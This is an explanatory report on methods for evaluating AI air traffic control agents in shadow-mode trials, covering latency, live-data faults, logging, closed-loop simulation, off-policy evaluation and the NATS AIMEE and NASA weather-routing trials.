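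The staff also need a rule for what to do if an observer notices on the trial screen that two real aircraft are heading for each other and nobody has acted. Staying silent to keep the experiment clean would be indefensible. The team can agree in advance that the observer will tell the operations supervisor, then mark that period in the log as no longer isolated.

To show that the trial can't disturb live service, the operator's engineers would:

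1. List every cable, account and person that connects the trial to the operation.
2. Try to send messages from the trial side and confirm that none arrives.
3. Crash the trial servers, fill their disks and request as much data as they can take, while measuring the response times of the operational system.
4. Repeat the measurements with the trial disconnected and compare the two.

They can do this first on a test copy of the operational system and then during a quiet night. The results become part of the case for legal approval. One person on each shift should also be able to disconnect the trial without asking anyone.

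This effort is reasonable even though a trial gives no instructions to aircraft. In September 2026, a fault at NATS's Prestwick centre led to at least 227 cancellations and disrupted more than 25,000 Ryanair passengers, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Air Traffic Control Hit by Second Fault in Two Weeks* (2026). Nothing suggests a trial caused it, but a trial that slowed a computer controllers rely on could cause similar disruption.

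### How late an answer can be

Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. The radar updates about every six seconds, so the gap shrinks by about 1.6 nautical miles between updates.

Suppose an agent detects such a pair at the same level, 40 miles apart, and wants to turn one of them by 30 degrees. Ignoring the time the turn itself takes, the distance at which they will pass is

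$$d = (D - vT)\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

where $D$ is the distance at detection, $v$ the closing speed, $T$ the delay before the aircraft turns and $\theta$ the angle of the turn. With a delay of 30 seconds, $d$ is 8.3 miles. With 60 seconds it is 6.2, and with 90 seconds 4.1. A real turn at that speed takes almost half a minute and costs about another mile, so the aircraft would pass roughly 7.3, 5.2 and 3.2 miles apart. A minute's delay uses up nearly all the margin over the 5-mile minimum, and 90 seconds leads to a loss of separation.

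Almost 30 seconds can pass between a radar measurement and the start of the aircraft's turn. The radar position may be six seconds old, and the data need a second or two to reach the cloud. The agent might then calculate for six seconds, the controller and pilot might need ten for the clearance and readback, and the crew might take another five to start the turn.

In shadow mode nobody has to speak, so a trial can easily make the agent look better than it is by accident. If the twin applies a clearance to the digital aircraft as soon as the agent produces it, the trial leaves out 15 of those seconds. The error grows when the agent sends several clearances together. At ten seconds each, ten clearances would occupy a real frequency for 100 seconds. The tenth would wait 90 seconds, long enough for a loss of separation in the head-on example. A fair trial would queue the clearances and release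 them at the speed of speech.

Keane and colleagues say messages should ideally pass between the twin and the agent within one radar update. This target excludes the agent's own calculation time. The twin is fast enough to help with planning. Pepper and colleagues run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so the twin can simulate five minutes of traffic in six seconds. Comparing 20 plans over those five minutes would take two minutes, unless many computers worked in parallel.

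Average delays can hide long ones, since a system that usually answers in two seconds may take 40 when the sector is busiest. The team should therefore also report the slowest answers. When an answer is late, the twin has to carry on without it, as real traffic would. An agent that ensures separation can tolerate an occasional late answer, because its earlier clearances already keep the aircraft apart.

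### Faults in live data

Researchers can clean an archive before they use it, but a live feed needs checking as it arrives. An agent that does well on recorded days may owe part of its success to corrections that somebody made afterwards. Common faults include:

| Fault | How it can mislead an agent | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in a radar track | The agent works from an old position | Last good position, length of the gap, any clearances given during it |
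| Stale flight plan | The agent expects a route the crew has abandoned | Time of the last update, and when the aircraft left the route |
| Two aircraft under one callsign | One aircraft seems to jump across the sky | Both original tracks and how the software separated them |
| Military or unplanned aircraft | The agent has no route or agreed level for it | Its track, and whether the agent received it |
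| Closed or newly combined sector | The agent sends a flight to the wrong frequency | Time of the change and time the agent learned of it |
| Late or missing message | The agent sees events in the wrong order | Message number, time sent and time received |

Some of these faults give no warning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study of an imagined later trial in which an agent advises a controller. It points out that a radar gap or stale flight plan could make the advice unreliable without either the agent or the controller noticing. Keane and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when data are older than a set limit. They would also record the live stream for a while and check that it matches the archived data for that period.

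Automatic data cleaning can introduce errors. When two aircraft share a callsign by mistake, the software may join their tracks and calculate an impossible speed. A simple filter would delete the points that produced that speed, and might remove a real aircraft from the data. Keane and colleagues want the software to separate the two tracks instead.

Military aircraft need particular care because the project removes them from its historical data, along with police aircraft and emergencies. If the same filter ran on the live feed, the agent might clear an airliner through the path of a military jet missing from its data. The trial should at least pass such aircraft to the agent as obstacles. Keane and colleagues also suggest defining which kinds of traffic the historical data covers and alerting the agent when live traffic falls outside them.

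In August 2023, NATS's flight planning system shut down after it received a valid plan in which two different waypoints had the same name. IBTimes UK reported 1,600 cancellations that day and an estimated cost to airlines of about £100 million. A trial's software will also receive unusual messages, and it should set them aside and keep running.

The team should decide before the trial which faults will stop a run. If it decides afterwards, it may be tempted to blame the agent's worst performance on faulty data. The team should keep faulty periods in the log and label them, so that others can repeat the analysis with and without them.

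### A log that others can check

A usable log lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct each decision. In this invented entry, the agent and the controller deal with the same pair of aircraft differently:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | 10:42:06: BAW123 climbing through flight level 240, AEU666 level at 300, wind forecast from 09:00 |
| Software version | Agent 2.3, twin 5.1, random seed 8841 |
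| Output | Turn AEU666 right 20 degrees; ready at 10:42:12, applied to the copy at 10:42:27 |
| Confidence | None available |
| Controller's action | Clears BAW123 to flight level 290; entry at 10:42:15 |
| Later outcome | Real aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart; digital copies pass 7 miles apart |

The snapshot has to contain what the agent received at the time, including any errors. If the team stores the corrected data instead, a sensible response to a false radar position will look like a blunder. The team also needs the random seed to repeat the run exactly, because the twin draws each aircraft's performance at random. The clocks have to agree too. Here the agent was ready three seconds before the controller's entry, so a five-second clock error could reverse the order.

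What confidence figure the system can show depends on the type of agent. Hawk follows rules and has no obvious figure to show, so leaving the confidence field empty is better than inventing a percentage. A learned agent may estimate its future reward. The case study of the imagined trial suggests showing that estimate to the controller, but warns that a low value means only that the estimated reward is lower. Researchers would still have to find out how the estimate relates to safety.

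Recording which other aircraft influenced a decision also helps. Procter and colleagues showed these aircraft to controllers, who noticed that Hawk was responding to one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots. At that rate it would take five minutes to gain a mile, and the controllers said the second aircraft had never been relevant. A reviewer who saw only the clearance might have blamed Hawk's choice of solution, when the mistake was treating the situation as a problem. Falcon's log can also include its full plan for every aircraft, whereas Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance.

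The controller's entry records the action but rarely the reason. The controller may have turned an aircraft to avoid traffic or a storm, or because a neighbouring controller asked. Someone can ask the controller after the shift, while they still remember, and add the answer to the log.

The log should also include decisions to do nothing. With one entry per radar update, an eight-hour run produces 4,800 entries, most of them without a clearance. These entries are the only record of moments when the agent should have acted and didn't.

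## Judging instructions that no aircraft followed

In a shadow trial, real aircraft follow only the controller's clearances, so researchers have to work out what the agent's clearances would have led to. They can do this in several ways, and the same agent can look excellent under one method and dangerous under another.

### Two jets and one turn

Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 are on tracks that cross at right angles (the numbers are again invented). Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, and both are ten minutes from the crossing point. AEU666 is level at flight level 300. BAW123 is passing flight level 200 on its way to 340 and climbing slowly, at 1,000 feet a minute, so it will reach level 300 at the crossing point, at the same time as AEU666.

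The agent would stop BAW123's climb at flight level 290. The aircraft would level off after nine minutes, pass 1,000 feet below AEU666 and resume its climb about half a minute after the crossing, when the two are 5 miles apart. BAW123 would fly level for roughly 90 seconds.

The controller lets BAW123 climb and, two minutes later, turns AEU666 by 10 degrees to pass behind it. For two aircraft at equal speeds that would otherwise meet, the distance between them at the closest point is

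$$d = 2L\,\sin(\gamma/2)\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

where $L$ is each aircraft's distance from the crossing point when the turn begins, $\gamma$ the angle between the tracks and $\theta$ the size of the turn. With $L$ at 64 miles, a right-angle crossing and a 10-degree turn, $d$ is 7.9 miles. The crossing angle matters a good deal. If the tracks met at 45 degrees, the same turn would leave only 4.3 miles, and the controller would need a bigger one.

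For the first two minutes, the radar picture is the same as it would have been under the agent's plan, because BAW123 climbs at the same rate either way. The picture starts to differ when AEU666 turns onto a heading that the agent didn't choose. From then on, there is no conflict left for the agent to solve. BAW123 climbs through level 290, where the agent would have stopped it.

### Going back to the real traffic every six seconds

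One remedy is to drop the agent's plan after every radar update and give the agent the real traffic again. Engineers call this open-loop running because the agent's output has no effect on its next input, whereas in closed-loop running it does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving systems, explains that the two kinds of test give different results because an open-loop test scores a system in situations the expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations it reached itself.

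Open-loop running has the advantage of needing no model of how aircraft move. It can show whether and how early the agent detected the conflict, and whether its first clearance was sensible. In the example, the agent responds two minutes before the controller does. But open-loop running can't show how the agent's plan would have turned out. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that open-loop tests can't measure how errors accumulate, how other road users respond, or whether a system can recover.

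Repeated resets also distort the count of disagreements. BAW123 never follows the instruction to stop at 290, so the agent may repeat it at all 20 radar updates before the turn. A simple tally would then count this one disagreement 20 times. The researchers should group such repeats, and also have to decide what record the agent gets of its earlier clearances. An agent that plans whole routes, as Falcon does, could make serious mistakes if its software still lists BAW123 as cleared to 290 when the real aircraft is cleared to 340.

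Self-driving research has some evidence on how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems tested both ways. A common open-loop score measures how far the system's planned path lies from the human driver's. Across seven systems, this score had almost no relation to closed-loop performance. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the ranks in its table give −0.14. The system with the paths closest to the human driver's ranked second to last in closed-loop tests.

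A score based on whether the planned path avoids collisions, makes progress and stays on the road did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But the system with the best safety marks fell from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving, largely because it drove too slowly. An air traffic agent could fail similarly if it stopped every climb early. Each decision would look safe, but aircraft would miss their exit levels and the sector would fill up.

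Eight systems are a small sample, and cars differ from airliners in many ways, but the results suggest that a team should score an agent's clearances by their likely consequences instead of by how closely they resemble the controller's. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which open-loop scores predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across different designs. If the same holds for air traffic, open-loop scores could help developers compare two versions of Hawk but would be a poor way to choose between Hawk and Falcon.

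### Letting the simulated copy fly on

The second remedy is to let simulated copies of the aircraft follow the agent's clearances for as long as they are in the sector. Project Bluebird plans to do this, and a similar method exists for cars. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) describes a virtual automated car that runs in the background while the physical car is driven normally.

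In the worked example, the copy of BAW123 levels off at flight level 290. If another aircraft is in the way there, the agent has to deal with it. The run therefore tests the whole plan, including the second clearance that sends BAW123 up to flight level 340. But the result now depends on the simulator, whose errors grow as the run continues.

A speed error adds distance every minute, while a misjudged pilot response adds a roughly fixed amount for each turn. If all the errors push the same way, the position error after time $t$ is about

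$$e(t) = \Delta v\,t + \sum_i 2v\,\delta_i\,\sin(\theta_i/2)$$

where $\Delta v$ is the error in speed, $v$ the aircraft's speed, $\delta_i$ the error in the pilot's response time for turn $i$, and $\theta_i$ the size of that turn. Suppose the speed is wrong by 17 knots, the twin's average airspeed error for descending Boeing 737-800s. After ten minutes, the copy is 2.8 miles from where the real aircraft would have been. If the aircraft has also made three 30-degree turns and the twin timed each pilot's response wrongly by ten seconds, that adds another 2.1 miles. The total is 4.9 miles, almost the whole separation minimum. Errors usually cancel to some extent, and if these were independent, the typical total would be nearer 3 miles.

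The time a pilot takes to act matters more for some clearances than others. After "descend when ready", one crew may begin at once and another may wait two minutes. At 2,000 feet a minute, the first crew would have descended 4,000 feet before the second began.

Small errors can also change the problem the agent has to solve. If the twin's BAW123 climbed at 1,200 feet a minute instead of 1,000, it would be 2,000 feet above AEU666 at the crossing point. The agent would have no conflict to resolve, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had missed one. To guard against this, the team can repeat the run many times with random climb rates and response times, and report how often each outcome occurs.

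Some plans are less sensitive than others to errors in the model. Once the agent has stopped BAW123's climb at flight level 290, the exact rate of climb hardly matters, because the aircraft will level off below AEU666. The separation produced by the controller's turn depends more on speed. If AEU666 flew 17 knots faster than expected, the gap would shrink from 7.9 miles to 6.6. A simulator can therefore predict separation by level more reliably than separation by heading.

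The surrounding traffic is another source of error because it keeps to its real tracks and doesn't react to the simulated aircraft. *DriveE2E* (2025), which puts a simulated car among replayed ones, lists this as its main limitation. The lack of reaction can make a safety score misleading. In tests of 20 saved versions of each of two driving models, *iPad* (2025) found that versions with better collision scores against replayed traffic tended to do worse in closed-loop driving. The suggested explanation is that replayed vehicles, unlike real ones, don't react.

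The problem is probably smaller in air traffic control, because airliners mostly respond to controllers and not to each other. The agent gives all the clearances inside its sector, so the traffic there responds to its decisions, but the neighbouring controllers do not. If the agent sends BAW123 across the boundary two minutes late, a real neighbour might move another aircraft to make room, but in the replay that aircraft stays on its recorded path. The team should have a controller review any conflict just outside the sector before counting it as the agent's error.

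### Resetting at fixed intervals

As a compromise, the team can let the copies run for a fixed time and then reset them to match the real traffic. Keane and colleagues propose this for testing the twin's trajectory model, resetting every six seconds or at each new clearance so that errors don't build up over a whole flight. For an agent, the interval has to be long enough to include the consequences of its clearances.

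A five-minute interval between resets would be too short in the example. The 17-knot speed error would add up to only 1.4 miles, but the aircraft would still be five minutes from the crossing point. The real AEU666 would already be three minutes into its detour at the reset, so the conflict would disappear before the agent's plan was tested. A 15-minute interval would include the crossing, but the model error would be larger.

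A clearance given one minute before a reset gets only one minute of follow-up, however long the interval between resets. The team can avoid this by using overlapping runs. It could start a new set of copies from the real traffic every five minutes, let each set run for 15 minutes, and score only the clearances from its first five. Every clearance would then get at least ten minutes of follow-up. The team can do most of this work from the recording after the shift, since only tests of delays and data faults need the live feed.

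Resets still hide slow failures. An agent might put each aircraft slightly out of position, so that the sector becomes unmanageable after 40 minutes. If the traffic is reset to the real controller's tidy arrangement every 15 minutes, the team will never see this failure, so it should also let some runs continue for a whole shift, even though the exact positions will be unreliable by the end.

### The hazards that controllers remove first

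Controllers solve most conflicts early, so real traffic rarely contains the situations that would test an agent hardest. This selection effect is easy to miss because the trial seems to cover everything that happened in the sector.

In the example, AEU666 turns with eight minutes to go, when a turn of just over 6 degrees would have been enough to keep 5 miles of separation. With two minutes to go, it would take about 26 degrees, and with one minute, more than 50, even ignoring the time the aircraft needs to turn. An agent given only real traffic gets plenty of practice at resolving conflicts early but almost none at the harder, late cases, which it will face if it makes mistakes of its own.

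The real controller's early action also hides what the agent would have done later. Suppose one agent would have turned AEU666 after three minutes and another would never have detected the conflict. If the controller acts after two minutes, neither agent has issued an instruction yet, so their records are identical. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that observation ends before the event of interest can occur. The two agents can be told apart only in a simulated copy of the traffic that continues without the controller's action.

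Researchers know a related problem from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. The program does well in situations like those in the recordings. After a mistake, it is in a situation the expert avoided, where it's more likely to make another. Suppose a program makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations, and in the worst case gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is then at most about

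$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

instead of $\varepsilon T$. In 30 minutes there are 300 radar updates. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the program would make 0.3 mistakes if it stayed in familiar situations, and up to 45 if it didn't. A real agent would presumably recover from many of its mistakes, but an open-loop trial can't show how many.

*LaWanle* (2026) uses two standard remedies for compounding errors in driving models. In one, called DAgger, the program drives, an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and developers add the answers to the training data. In the other, the program trains on examples of an expert recovering from a bad position. This is relevant to Bluebird because, according to Keane and colleagues, its reinforcement learning agent also uses behavioural cloning, a simple form of imitation learning. Hawk and Falcon don't learn by imitation, but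 they too may behave badly in situations that their developers rarely saw.

Controllers can use the twin to test recovery. According to Pepper and colleagues, a controller can take over individual aircraft in a simulation while an agent is running. The controller could bring BAW123 and AEU666 to within two minutes of the crossing point at the same level, then hand them back to the agent to see what it does.

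Testers of earlier tools had a similar difficulty with recorded traffic. Oaks and Paglione, in *Generation of Realistic Air Traffic Scenarios Using a Genetic Algorithm*, note that scenarios based on recorded live data often need modification before use. One method is to shift some flights in time, so that aircraft that passed each other safely now come into conflict. This makes the traffic less realistic, because the original controllers' clearances no longer fit it. These tests can't show how often the agent would get into such conflicts in service, since that depends on its own mistakes.

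### Reweighting the controllers' decisions

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for judging one decision-maker from the records of another. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) It gives extra weight to cases in which the controllers happened to do what the agent would have done. The basic formula is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\mu(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}\right)R_i$$

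$N$ is the number of recorded runs and $R_i$ is the result of run $i$, such as the extra distance flown. In that run, $s_{it}$ is the situation at decision $t$ and $a_{it}$ is the clearance the controller gave. The controllers would choose that clearance with probability $\mu$ and the agent with probability $\pi$. The ratio of these probabilities is called an importance weight.

Suppose the records contain 100 crossings like the one above. Controllers stopped the climb in 20 of them and turned the other aircraft in 80. The agent would always stop the climb, so the 80 turns have a weight of zero and the 20 stops have a weight of 1 divided by 0.2, which is 5. If those stops led to 90 seconds of level flight on average, the formula gives 90 seconds as the expected level flight per crossing under the agent's policy. The estimate needs no simulator, because real aircraft flew all 20 stops.

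Now suppose controllers never stopped the climb. All 100 cases have a weight of zero, so the formula gives a cost of zero, as if there were no level flight and no losses of separation. The agent looks perfect only because there is no evidence about it. The method works only if $\mu$ is above zero wherever $\pi$ is, which means that controllers must sometimes take every action the agent might take. This requirement will probably fail for the agent's most dangerous clearances, which are the most important to evaluate, because trained controllers are unlikely ever to give them.

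Long sequences of decisions leave few usable runs, even when every action is in the records. If a rule-based agent has an 80% chance of matching the controller at each of 20 decisions, it matches all 20 in only about 1.2% of runs, and the formula discards the rest. The team could get more matches by grouping similar clearances, for example by treating all turns behind an aircraft as one action. But a 5-degree turn that fails to preserve separation would then count the same as a 10-degree turn that works.

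The team also has to estimate $\mu$, because nobody records how likely a controller was to choose a different instruction. That estimate can be misleading if the controller knew something that isn't in the data. For example, if controllers mostly stop climbs when pilots report turbulence above, those flights aren't a fair sample of what would happen if a climb were stopped on a smooth day.

Off-policy evaluation may still be useful for short, routine choices that controllers don't always make the same way, such as when to send an aircraft to the next frequency. For conflicts, the team will have to rely mainly on simulation and expert judgement.

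### Scoring the same ten minutes

Imagine a second agent that never gives any clearance. The scores for the worked example would be roughly as follows, assuming that no other traffic is involved:

| Score | Controller | Agent that stops the climb | Agent that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the controller over 100 radar updates | Not applicable | About 80% | 99% |
| Losses of separation in the real traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
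| Losses of separation in a closed-loop simulation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ensured separation | After two minutes | From the start | Never |
| Extra distance | 1.6 nautical miles | None, but 90 seconds of level flight | None |
| Number of clearances | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agent that never acts leaves the aircraft on course for a collision, yet it scores better than the other agent on agreement with the controller and number of clearances, scores the same on distance, and avoids the 90 seconds of level flight. It disagrees with the controller only at the moment of the turn. The other agent disagrees at about 20 updates because it starts solving the problem earlier.

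An agent that never issues an instruction will also agree with the controller most of the time. If each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector and receives five clearances, the controller gives it no instruction at 115 of its 120 radar updates, so the silent agent agrees about 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result for cars, in which a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on a leading benchmark.

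Most conflicts have several good solutions, so an agent that disagrees with the controller isn't necessarily wrong. To interpret an agreement score, the team needs to know how often controllers agree with each other. It could show the same traffic to several controllers separately and record what each would do. If two controllers chose the same solution in 60% of conflicts, for example, an agent that matched a controller in 55% would agree with controllers almost as often as they agree with each other. The team would still need to review each disagreement, since a few of the agent's solutions might be dangerous.

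Counting losses of separation is essential, but the count reflects the agent's instructions only in simulation, where errors in the simulation model also affect it. In the real traffic, the controller has already prevented the losses. Losses should also be so rare that an ordinary trial may contain none, even if the agent isn't safe enough to use.

Checking for ensured separation can reveal weaknesses even when there are no losses of separation, as it did in the exams. By this standard, the agent did better than the controller for the first two minutes, when BAW123 had clearance to climb through AEU666's level and nothing else kept them apart. But the result depends on how much uncertainty the check allows for. The controller's turn leaves 6.6 miles between the aircraft if AEU666 flies 17 knots too fast, but only 4.1 miles if its track is also 3 degrees closer to the old one than planned.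 A strict check would fail the turn, although the controller would have several minutes to correct it.

Efficiency scores have to combine different kinds of inefficiency. The controller's turn takes AEU666 about 11 miles off its route. If the aircraft then heads for a waypoint 100 miles further along, it flies an extra 1.6 miles, which takes 12 seconds. The agent's plan adds no distance but keeps BAW123 at a lower level for 90 seconds, and it may burn more fuel there. Pepper and colleagues include 3Di, a NATS score that covers horizontal and vertical inefficiency. They also measure fuel use, but Keane and colleagues point out that actual fuel figures aren't available, so the twin has to estimate them from BADA.

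A low number of clearances can be good, because it leaves the radio free, but it can also mean that the agent failed to issue a clearance that was needed. In a study by Procter and colleagues, controllers who watched Hawk couldn't understand why it kept an aircraft on a heading when it could have let the aircraft resume its own navigation. They called this "over controlling". Because the fault was a missing clearance, it would have lowered Hawk's count and made its performance look better.

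Keane and colleagues propose that an agent should match experienced controllers on most of these scores, but they expect it to maintain minimum separation at all times. The comparison has to use the same kind of traffic for both. If the agent's aircraft are simulated and the controller's are real, a twin whose aircraft climb slightly too fast could make the agent look more efficient. Pepper and colleagues mention a mode in which simulated aircraft follow recorded clearances, so the controller's traffic could be simulated too. If both simulations used the same random climb rates and delays, many of the twin's errors would cancel out. Over a long run, though, the comparison would become unfair to the controller, who chose those clearances for the real traffic and can't adjust them when a simulated aircraft behaves differently.

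### Hiding who gave the clearances

Expert graders can judge qualities that numerical scores don't measure, such as whether a plan leaves room for the next problem. But they may be biased for or against a machine, so the team should hide whether the agent or the controller handled the traffic. Instructors graded a mixture of trainee and agent runs in the reliability study by Carvell and colleagues, who don't report whether the instructors knew which runs were the agent's.

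For blind grading, the grader would need to see both runs on the same display, with the same simulated aircraft and the same delay for each radio message. Five clearances in one second or a display of planned routes would reveal the agent. Even then, an experienced controller may well recognise Falcon by its unusual paths, so the team can ask graders to guess who controlled each run. If there are equal numbers of human and agent runs and graders guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

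The order of the runs can also affect the grades. One controller in the study by Procter and colleagues said that when an agent fails to act early on a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative". That is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a tool, but an early mistake could lower the grades for everything that follows. Showing short clips in random order, with several graders for each, would reduce this effect. The graders should also see some full runs, because a clip that ends after five minutes can't show how the agent handles the traffic its own decisions have created.

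## What earlier shadow trials of control tools found

Organisations that run shadow trials rarely publish enough for outsiders to apply these methods. NASA is an exception. Its researchers gave a detailed account of a tool that reroutes flights around storms. NATS has described two trials of an AI system called AIMEE but released almost no figures. EUROCONTROL doesn't seem to have published any shadow results for ARGOS, its prototype for automating controllers' decisions.

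### AIMEE and the hidden runway

Low cloud can hide Heathrow's runways from the control tower while the air at ground level stays clear. Controllers then can't see whether a landed aircraft has left the runway, so they leave bigger gaps between arrivals and the airport loses landing capacity. In January 2019 NATS began testing whether cameras and a neural network could monitor the runway instead. NATS said at launch that the non-operational trial would cover 50,000 arrivals and that it would then present the findings to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator.

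Avionics International's *NATS Continues Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Low Visibility Procedures at Heathrow* (2020) describes the set-up. NATS put 18 high-resolution cameras on the tower and another 20 along the airfield. Searidge Technologies, which built AIMEE, trained the network on archived footage to pick out the aircraft in each image. When an aircraft has left the safety strip around the runway, AIMEE alerts the controller, who decides whether to clear the next arrival to land.

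By March 2020, NATS had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals on the northern runway. Andy Taylor, who runs its digital tower work, called the results good. In *Digital towers, artificial intelligence, and the next generation of airport air traffic*, Taylor (2022) added that AIMEE could identify aircraft in poor weather and in darkness, when the cameras did better than the human eye. This is the main known finding from live running. Taylor doesn't mention false alerts, dirty lenses or lost video, though a trial of that size must have had some.

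He gives no error rate either, and neither does Avionics International. A single error rate wouldn't be enough anyway, because late and early alerts have very different consequences. If AIMEE were right about 99.9% of 40,000 arrivals, for example, it would be wrong about 40. The airport would lose a few seconds each time if those 40 alerts were late, but the project would probably end if they reported the runway clear while an aircraft's tail was still over it.

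The sample also provides little evidence about fog. In March 2020 Taylor still wanted to find out whether AIMEE worked when pilots could see less than 1,800 feet along the runway, and ideally down to 75 metres. The task changes in those conditions because controllers have to keep aircraft away from the radio beam that guides the next arrival. An aircraft that has left the runway may still be in the way.

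Colin Rigby of Keele University raised a related worry in *One of the world's busiest airports is piloting using AI to assist* (Min, 2024). Rigby suspected that such systems learn mostly from routine operations, whereas controllers need them when something has gone wrong. A large shadow sample doesn't remove this problem, because even 40,000 arrivals may include very few hard cases, such as an aircraft that stops halfway through its turn off the runway.

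It's also not entirely clear that the whole trial was in shadow mode. Avionics International describes controllers receiving AIMEE's alerts and says pilots hear the same words whether or not it is in use. If those controllers were handling the traffic, AIMEE was advising them rather than running in shadow mode. But NATS called the trial non-operational, so the article may well describe how controllers would use AIMEE in operation rather than what happened in the trial.

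Progress since then has been slow. NATS planned to submit its analysis to the CAA in 2020. Two years later, Taylor wrote that the technology was not ready for full operational deployment and that the team planned to test it in more varied weather. Min reported in November 2024 that NATS was still testing it, and gave the same figure of 40,000 flights. In 2025, Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* also described it as being tested.

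NATS plans to have a digital contingency tower at Heathrow by 2027, from which controllers could work without seeing the runways. In November 2025 NATS (2025) also announced plans for a joint venture in digital towers with the Spanish company Indra. These plans don't show whether Heathrow's controllers now rely on AIMEE's runway alerts, and there is no public evidence that they do.

### AIMEE and pilots' voices

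Taylor describes a second non-operational trial, in which AIMEE worked on radio calls. In these calls, a pilot asks for a route clearance, and the controller replies with the route and a transponder code, which identifies the aircraft on radar. AIMEE had to interpret the request, check it against the electronic flight strips, and produce either the clearance or a request for clarification. It also had to interpret the pilot's readback of the clearance.

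According to Taylor, AIMEE did very well on real pilots' transmissions when it had enough training data, but was far from ready to deploy. He again gives no figures, and doesn't say how long the trial lasted or how many calls it included.

Most of this task can be checked from a recording, by listening to what the pilot said and looking up the route and code the pilot should have received. But if AIMEE decided to ask the pilot to repeat something, the pilot never heard the question. The recording therefore can't show whether the second attempt would have been clearer, or whether pilots would speak differently to a machine. Testing either would require AIMEE to answer on a real frequency.

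### Routes around storms in Texas

Airline dispatchers in the United States have to file a flight plan 45 minutes before the aircraft leaves the gate. If there are thunderstorms, the plan may include a long detour, which can become unnecessary once the storms have moved. NASA built Dynamic Weather Routes (DWR) to find flights with detours they no longer need. The software searches continuously for shorter routes that still avoid the weather, and alerts airline staff when one could save about five minutes or more. Each suggested route takes the aircraft to a later point on its planned route, either directly or through one or two extra waypoints.

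DWR is closer to flow management than to separation. A controller still has to approve each new route and keep the aircraft apart.

*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) covers the first three months of a trial at the airline's operations centre in Fort Worth, from 31 July to 31 October 2012. NASA had already run the tool on 14 hours of recorded traffic from five stormy days and found that 171 flights could have saved an average of about ten minutes each. The trial was meant to show whether these savings existed in live operations and what would hinder them.

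The team planned to start in shadow mode, with the display in a weather-planning area beside the operations floor, and to have staff evaluate routes for 100 flights before the airline requested any. This plan soon failed because staff needed to be on the operations floor to judge whether a route made sense under current conditions. Nine days after installing the display, the team moved it to the desk where the airline deals with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator and air traffic control operator. Staff there found some of the routes usable straight away and began requesting them.

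So a shadow trial turned into advisory use because the people watching it liked what they saw. This was fairly harmless because every request still went through a pilot and a controller. It would have been much more worrying with a tool that proposed headings to controllers a minute before a conflict.

### From 637 suggestions to 11 reroutes

DWR produced suggestions for 637 American Airlines flights over the three months. The staff had time to evaluate 156 of them and accepted 71. According to their comments, they requested or coordinated a reroute for 19. McNally and colleagues then searched the FAA's records for matching route changes and could confidently attribute 11 reroutes to DWR. The 71 accepted routes were predicted to save 470 minutes in total, and the 11 reroutes saved 78 minutes.

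Some of the gap comes from strict counting. A few other flights received similar routes soon after staff accepted DWR's suggestion, but nobody had recorded a request, so the researchers left them out.

McNally and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 45%, or 71 out of 156. But staff cancelled another 67 suggestions without accepting or rejecting them, and they were supposed to use "cancel" for routes that might be acceptable later. If those 67 are among the 156, staff rejected only about 18 outright and accepted 80% of the routes they decided on. A shadow trial could report either percentage, and the two would give very different impressions of the tool.

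The predicted saving per flight held up much better than the number of flights:

| Stage | Flights | Minutes saved | Minutes per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, before the trial | 171 | About 1,700, predicted | About 10 |
| Live suggestions, all airlines | 2,671 | 23,278, predicted | 8.7 |
| Suggestions that American Airlines staff accepted | 71 | 470, predicted | 6.6 |
| Reroutes traced to DWR in 2012 | 11 | 78, achieved | 7.1 |
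| Later use, January 2013 to September 2014 | 526 | 3,290, achieved | 6.3 |

The last row comes from *Dynamic Weather Routes*, a paper on two years of testing at the airline. The rows cover different flights, and staff presumably pursued the more promising routes, so the table isn't a clean comparison. Still, anyone relying only on the shadow estimates would have been off by a few minutes on the time a reroute saved and by a factor of more than fifty on the number of reroutes.

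That factor fell as the airline used DWR more. Achieved savings averaged about 26 minutes a month in the first trial and 157 in the later period. The tool may also have improved. The weather doesn't explain the increase, because the first three months were in the storm season and the later period included two winters.

Staff judging live suggestions found several problems that the researchers could have discovered without rerouting any aircraft. Some routes crossed the airspace where arrivals to Dallas were merging and descending. NASA had deliberately kept these routes because controllers may allow them when there are few arrivals, and the airline's staff knew when controllers wouldn't. Other routes conflicted with standard detours that the FAA had imposed on groups of flights, passed through overloaded sectors, or went too close to storms. The developers responded by showing which detours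 were in force and by rejecting routes through narrow gaps in the weather, such as those less than 25 nautical miles wide.

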